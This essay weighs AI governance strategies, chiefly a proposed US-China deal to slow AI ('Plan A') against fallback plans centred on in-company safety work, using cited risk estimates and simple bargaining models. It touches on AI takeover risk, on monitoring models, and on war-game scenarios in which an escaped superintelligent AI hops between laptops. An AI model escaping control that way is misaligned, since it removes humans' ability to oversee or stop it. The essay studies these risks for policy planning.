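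| Whose estimates of the risk | Overall risk avoided by one more point of Plan A | Chance of Plan D | How much safer Plan D must become to match it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, October 2025 | 0.38 points | 28% (his July 2026 figure) | 1.4 points |
| Greenblatt, July 2026 | 0.26 points | 28% | 0.9 points |
| Lifland, July 2026 | 0.47 points | 25% | 1.9 points |

On all three sets of estimates, making Plan A one percentage point more likely is worth about as much as making Plan D one or two points safer. A few dozen people at an AI company might plausibly make Plan D that much safer by monitoring the company's models more closely or keeping their reasoning readable. Nobody knows how many people it would take to make a treaty between two nuclear powers one percentage point more likely. This is the argument for Greenblatt's conclusion that most effort should go into Plans C and D.

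Even if most effort goes to more feasible plans, some could still go to less feasible ones. Greenblatt, quoted by Mowshowitz, says that Plan A isn't likely to happen but that pushing for something like it seems worthwhile.

### What would reverse the advice

The calculation changes if hurried safety work achieves little, as Kokotajlo expects. He estimates a 70% takeover risk under *AI 2040*'s Plan C, so each percentage point of probability shifted from Plan C to Plan A reduces the overall risk by at least 0.4 points. With Greenblatt's estimate of 20%, the same shift reduces it by almost nothing. Kokotajlo and Greenblatt can therefore have good reason to divide their time differently, even though they wrote the same plan. A safety researcher and a senator can too, because they have influence over different things.

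Partial success could also make campaigning more valuable, since Greenblatt thinks even a half-finished Plan A would do some good. Suppose a campaign adds one percentage point to the chance of a full Plan A and three points to the chance of a weaker deal that is half as effective. On Greenblatt's July figures, the full plan would contribute 0.26 points of risk reduction and the weaker deal 0.39, for a total of 0.65. A safety team would have to make Plan D 2.3 points safer to match that.

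His 2025 ranking is also based only on misalignment. Even if a safety team succeeded completely under Plan D, the company that won the race would control perfectly obedient AIs. Lifland gives Plan D a 10% chance of a great future and Plan A 42%, and better alignment would close only part of that gap. Someone who worries mainly about concentrated power should therefore give Plan A more weight than it has in the table.

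The first month of work on a neglected plan is usually worth more than the hundredth month on a popular one. *We need breadth-first AI safety plans* recommends considering several scenarios before going deep into any, because the earliest branches cover the most probability. If a thousand people were refining Plan D and nobody had drafted a treaty, the next person should probably draft one.

### Whether Washington and Beijing could accept the same deal

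Kokotajlo's team puts the chance of Plan A, or something like it, at 5 to 20%. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the United States would give up its lead in algorithms, because everyone could read its research, but keep its lead in compute, which the deal would lock in. He has no strong opinion on the exact terms and expects the two governments to add and remove concessions until both can accept the result.

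Friedman doubts that such terms exist. Access to American algorithms and time to catch up would attract Beijing, but Washington is most likely to refuse those concessions. A deal that preserved a decisive American advantage would look to Beijing like containment. A commentator cited by Mowshowitz thinks that China might accept equality in AI but never a deal that made American superiority permanent. If so, the compute advantage meant to win Washington's support could lead Beijing to reject the deal.

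Mowshowitz grants that in this case there may be no terms both governments would accept. But he argues that when a deal offers very large gains, the parties often find a way to share them, and that many peace treaties contain concessions that looked impossible until the day they were signed.

A simple model shows when large gains are enough for a deal. Suppose a safe future is worth 100 to America and China together, and an AI disaster leaves both with nothing. Each government compares its share under a deal with what it expects from a race. In the first row of the table, both governments expect America to get 70 and China 30 if a race ends safely. A race has a 50% chance of disaster, so it is worth 35 to America and 15 to China. A deal with a 20% chance of disaster is worth 80 in total, 30 more than the race, and the two governments can bargain over that difference.

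| What the governments believe | Value of a race to America | Value of a race to China | Total value of a deal | Left to bargain over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of disaster is 50% in a race and 20% under a deal; both expect America to get 70 | 35 | 15 | 80 | 30 |
| Same risks; America expects to get 70 and China expects to get 60 | 35 | 30 | 80 | 15 |
| Risk is 20% in a race and 10% under a deal; America expects 70 and China expects 60 | 56 | 48 | 90 | Nothing, since together they want 104 |

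If both sides are confident, the room for a deal halves, and if they also think the danger is small, it disappears. Mowshowitz's argument therefore works only if both governments believe the danger is large. It also assumes that each cares about how much it gets, not about who gets more. If American voters insisted on staying ahead and Chinese leaders insisted on catching up, no way of dividing the gains, however large, would satisfy both.

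Chinese leaders' views are probably closest to the last row at present. Kokotajlo thinks that these leaders don't take loss of control very seriously and expect to prevail in the long run, and that they are unlikely to want a deal while they hold both views. He expects at least one view to change, either because incidents like the Hugging Face attack alarm them or because they realise that America's compute will keep it ahead until superintelligence arrives.

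A critic of the AI Futures Project's deal is less sure that China will come to feel it is losing. The critic puts the American lead in AI models at perhaps eight months, while China leads in batteries, electricity, industrial robots and much else. Kokotajlo replied that if China caught up, it would have less reason to sign, but the United States would have more. The country that is behind has the stronger motive, so the leader is usually harder to persuade, and Kokotajlo guesses that the leader will be the United States.

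Friedman adds that Chinese leaders might fully understand the danger and still prefer a weaker AI industry that the Communist Party controls to a stronger one that foreigners inspect. Better information about AI would not change that preference. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog suspects that China might instead sign an agreement eagerly and cheat, because slowing America would benefit China even if its covert project failed. But China would have the same reason to sign if it expected to lose the race and meant to comply, so its willingness to sign would reveal little about its intentions.

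### Missing rules and missing chips

A deal might also fail because it leaves too much unsettled. The critic of the AI Futures Project's deal notes that it describes in detail how each country could destroy the other's new chips, but leaves the two leaders to bargain over which kinds of AI research to forbid. Agreements usually exist to narrow such bargaining, as the World Trade Organization's dispute settlement system is supposed to do. A leader who signed would accept a definite vulnerability to a rival in return for protection from an uncertain danger. The rival might even destroy the chips for a purpose the deal didn't intend. If China's economy came to depend less on AI than America's, destroying everyone's chips could leave China stronger.

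Kokotajlo replied that his team had debated how much structure to impose and would gladly adopt a better procedure if someone proposed one. He considers research transparency an improvement even without such rules. That may be true once a deal exists, but the objection was that leaders would hesitate to sign one. The critic also suspects that a tie-breaking rule is missing because one that suited Washington would tend not to suit Beijing.

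Smuggling is a more practical obstacle. If chips enter China illegally, the Chinese government may not know where they are, and then it could not prove its good faith even if it wanted to. Kokotajlo thinks the United States should either enforce its export controls properly or repeal them. He also thinks China would take an American offer more seriously if the United States had already accepted burdensome rules at home.

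Friedman would start much smaller, with crisis hotlines, advance notice of certain activities, shared tests for a few catastrophic abilities, inspections of declared civilian data centres and human control over the use of nuclear weapons. The United States could relax some export controls in return. Each obligation would be narrow, countries would have to give notice before withdrawing, and domestic laws would help the agreement survive a change of leader. Plan A would be a possible but distant end point. This is a more believable way to build trust than a single grand bargain, but it is slower, and Kokotajlo's median forecast is that AI will fully automate AI research in only about two years.

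### How governments and the public are moving

The United States and China already have a dialogue on AI, but neither has signed the Paris declaration of November 2026 or committed to limiting the most advanced AI.

Wider diplomacy is slow. On 23 November 2026, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for a global framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. Two days earlier, after 13 years of discussion, governments meeting in Geneva had agreed to start developing rules on autonomous weapons. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that experts have two years to draft a text and that governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. If talks on a superintelligence treaty began now and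 also took 15 years to produce a text, it would be ready in 2041, a year after superintelligence arrives in *AI 2040*.

Plan A would begin with two governments, so that comparison is too pessimistic. But Guterres's deadline looks very optimistic, unless the framework requires little or something frightens the governments into acting quickly.

Kokotajlo says that many Americans worry about the water that data centres use, and that a significant fraction think AI could take over and kill everyone. Nearly everyone who thought about advanced AI, he says, had expected the public to worry mainly about jobs. He also says that large parts of the American public want heavy regulation whatever other countries do. This helps domestic rules more than it helps Plan A, since a voter can want American companies to slow down without wanting them to share their research with China.

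The companies' positions have changed too. Kokotajlo told Lawfare in August 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic had more or less endorsed a July petition by AI company employees on pacing AI development. He found this very encouraging, because the companies had until then basically said they would race.

### Crises and the plans that are ready for them

Estimates of feasibility are based on current politics, which a crisis can change within weeks. In *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander cites the economist Milton Friedman's argument that real political change happens only in crises, and that whoever has a plausible plan ready shapes what follows. Alexander asks opponents of Plan A what they expect a frightened government to do instead, and whether they would like it better. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement similarly argues that if survival probably requires a sudden burst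 of political will, people should prepare for one even though it is unlikely.

Almost nobody in January 2020 expected that year's Covid lockdowns and cash payments, which shows that the first half of the argument is right. Kokotajlo sees a smaller example in the Trump administration, which went from opposing nearly all AI regulation to restricting Claude. He also cites the Second World War, when the United States and the Soviet Union went from near-enemies to allies after Hitler invaded the Soviet Union. They still spied on each other, but their staffs worked together constantly, and he imagines Plan A working the same way.

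The pandemic also shows what happens when part of a plan is missing. The American relief package of March 2020 added a flat $600 a week to unemployment benefits, largely because many states' old computer systems could not calculate a share of each person's former wage. As a result, many low-paid workers received more than they had earned in their jobs. The government had the will and the money to act, but it had to rely on existing systems. An AI deal made in a crisis would likewise depend on which monitoring devices already existed.

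An emergency halt on AI could continue indefinitely, as lockdowns did, if nobody had agreed what evidence would end it. Mowshowitz says that someone who foresaw long lockdowns should have foreseen the cash payments too. But he failed to predict that the lockdowns would continue indefinitely without either ending the problem or collapsing under it.

A crisis can also favour a bad plan. IFP fears a crude ban on data centres, but a government could instead weaken safety rules to beat China. Which plan benefits probably depends on the kind of crisis. An AI that escaped from an American laboratory would strengthen the case for slowing down together, whereas a Chinese cyberattack that used AI would strengthen the case for a national project. Milton Friedman's argument applies to any plausible plan that is ready, including one for sabotaging China.

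Timing is the greater weakness. In Kokotajlo's role-playing games, the players acting as the American and Chinese governments quite often agreed to unplug their data centres, but usually after a superintelligent AI had escaped. Three or four games ended with nearly all the world's data centres shut down, a secret government project still running on smuggled chips, and the escaped AI moving from one group of laptops to another. In one game, AIs at several companies advised a pause because they didn't think they could align the next generation, but the players acting as chief executives told them to go faster.

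A written plan takes little effort to produce, so it can still be worth having. Suppose there is a 40% chance that a serious crisis comes early enough to act on, and that having a plan ready raises the chance of a good deal in that crisis from 5% to 15%. The plan then adds four percentage points to the overall chance of a good deal. On Greenblatt's July figures, that would cut the takeover risk by about one point. Lowering the risk under Plan D by nearly four points would have the same effect. If the chance of such a crisis were only 10%, the plan's benefit would be a quarter as large.

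### The charge of authoritarianism

Ramez Naam, whom Mowshowitz quotes, accepts that Plan A is meant to prevent tyranny but says its restrictions violate at least the spirit of the First and Fourth Amendments, which protect free speech and limit searches. Naam wants AI safety to preserve a decentralised, private society in which companies and governments check one another. Mowshowitz replies that restricting the use of chips is not comparable to twentieth-century totalitarianism, and that Naam offers no plan of his own for achieving these aims with AI as powerful as Plan A predicts.

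The critic of the AI Futures Project's deal objects more specifically that nearly all AI would run in data centres whose activity governments could read, at a time when people used AI to run their businesses and plan their political campaigns. Plan A includes a promise to some users that nobody will store their conversations, but it caps the number of chips that can offer this. The critic puts the worldwide caps at the equivalent of 100,000 H100s with full protection, 100 million with partial protection and 100 billion with none. If all three caps were reached, about one chip in a million would offer full privacy. The plan also has no mechanism to make governments keep even this promise, although it has an elaborate one to stop them leaving the deal.

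Kokotajlo answered that Plan A would still work if it allowed far more private computing and dropped its ban on new open-weight models. This concession is important because a government could remove much of what alarms the critics and keep the slowdown. He also argues that surveillance would be worse under Plans B, C and D, where fewer companies control the best AI and the public can't see how they train it. He thinks a dictator needs an army of AIs that no comparable army can check, and that Plan A prevents this by keeping companies close in AI capability.

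Another participant in the discussion was not persuaded, arguing that for any plan that spreads power, there is a similar plan that spreads it a little less, and the governments carrying out the plan will prefer the second. China might accept Plan A more readily without the privacy rules, and a US president might not mind dropping them. Public pressure could prevent this, but the participant doubted that voters would watch closely enough.

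Both sides have a point, and much depends on when superintelligence arrives. If it is near, an unchecked race could give a few people more power than any inspection system would. If it is decades away, governments would gain new ways to watch people without preventing a comparable danger. In either case, it helps to use Vitalik Buterin's distinction between a switch that shuts down everyone's AI, including the user's own, and one that lets its owner cut off opponents and exempt friends. The first is harder to abuse. Plan A's threat to destroy chips is closer to the first kind, though its power to inspect data centres could help someone use the second.

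### Whether the ambitious plan helps its fallbacks

Many early steps towards Plan A would be useful even without a deal. Kokotajlo wants the government to track chips, pay for verification research, recruit people who can evaluate AI models, protect whistleblowers and make companies disclose more about how they train their models. Chip tracking would also help to enforce export controls or a halt. Government experts could judge whether a company had passed an agreed trigger, and whistleblowers could reveal that a company was ignoring its own safety policy. If these steps make up most of the work in the next two years, supporters of different plans have little to disagree about during that time.

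An ambitious campaign can make even these steps harder. Most people will never read Plan A, and Mowshowitz expects them to reduce it to a few sentences about slowing down, dealing with China and monitoring computers. A senator who supports chip tracking to stop smuggling might oppose it if it looked like the first stage of a global slowdown. If campaigners hid that aim, the opposition would be worse when it came out. They would do better to say openly that they want a deal, and to show that chip tracking is worthwhile without one.

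A backlash could outweigh the benefit of campaigning for Plan A. Suppose a campaign adds one percentage point to the chance of Plan A, but the backlash shifts one percentage point of probability from Plan D to Plan E, in which companies make almost no safety effort. On Greenblatt's July figure for Plan A, the campaign lowers risk by 0.26 points and the backlash raises it by 0.30, so overall risk rises slightly. On his October figure, the campaign lowers risk by 0.38 points, so overall risk falls slightly. Nobody has measured a backlash of this kind, and a campaign could also have the opposite effect if demanding an international slowdown made a modest domestic law look like a reasonable compromise.

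Some steps help one plan but hurt another. Plan C needs a leading company that is a few months ahead, but research transparency lets its rivals catch up. If the United States published its companies' methods to encourage a deal and the talks then failed, it would have lost the lead it needed to fall back on Plan C. Sabotaging Chinese projects would give a national project more time but make a deal less likely. A government that wants to keep both options can therefore track chips and build monitoring devices now, but should wait for China to sign before it makes its companies publish their research.
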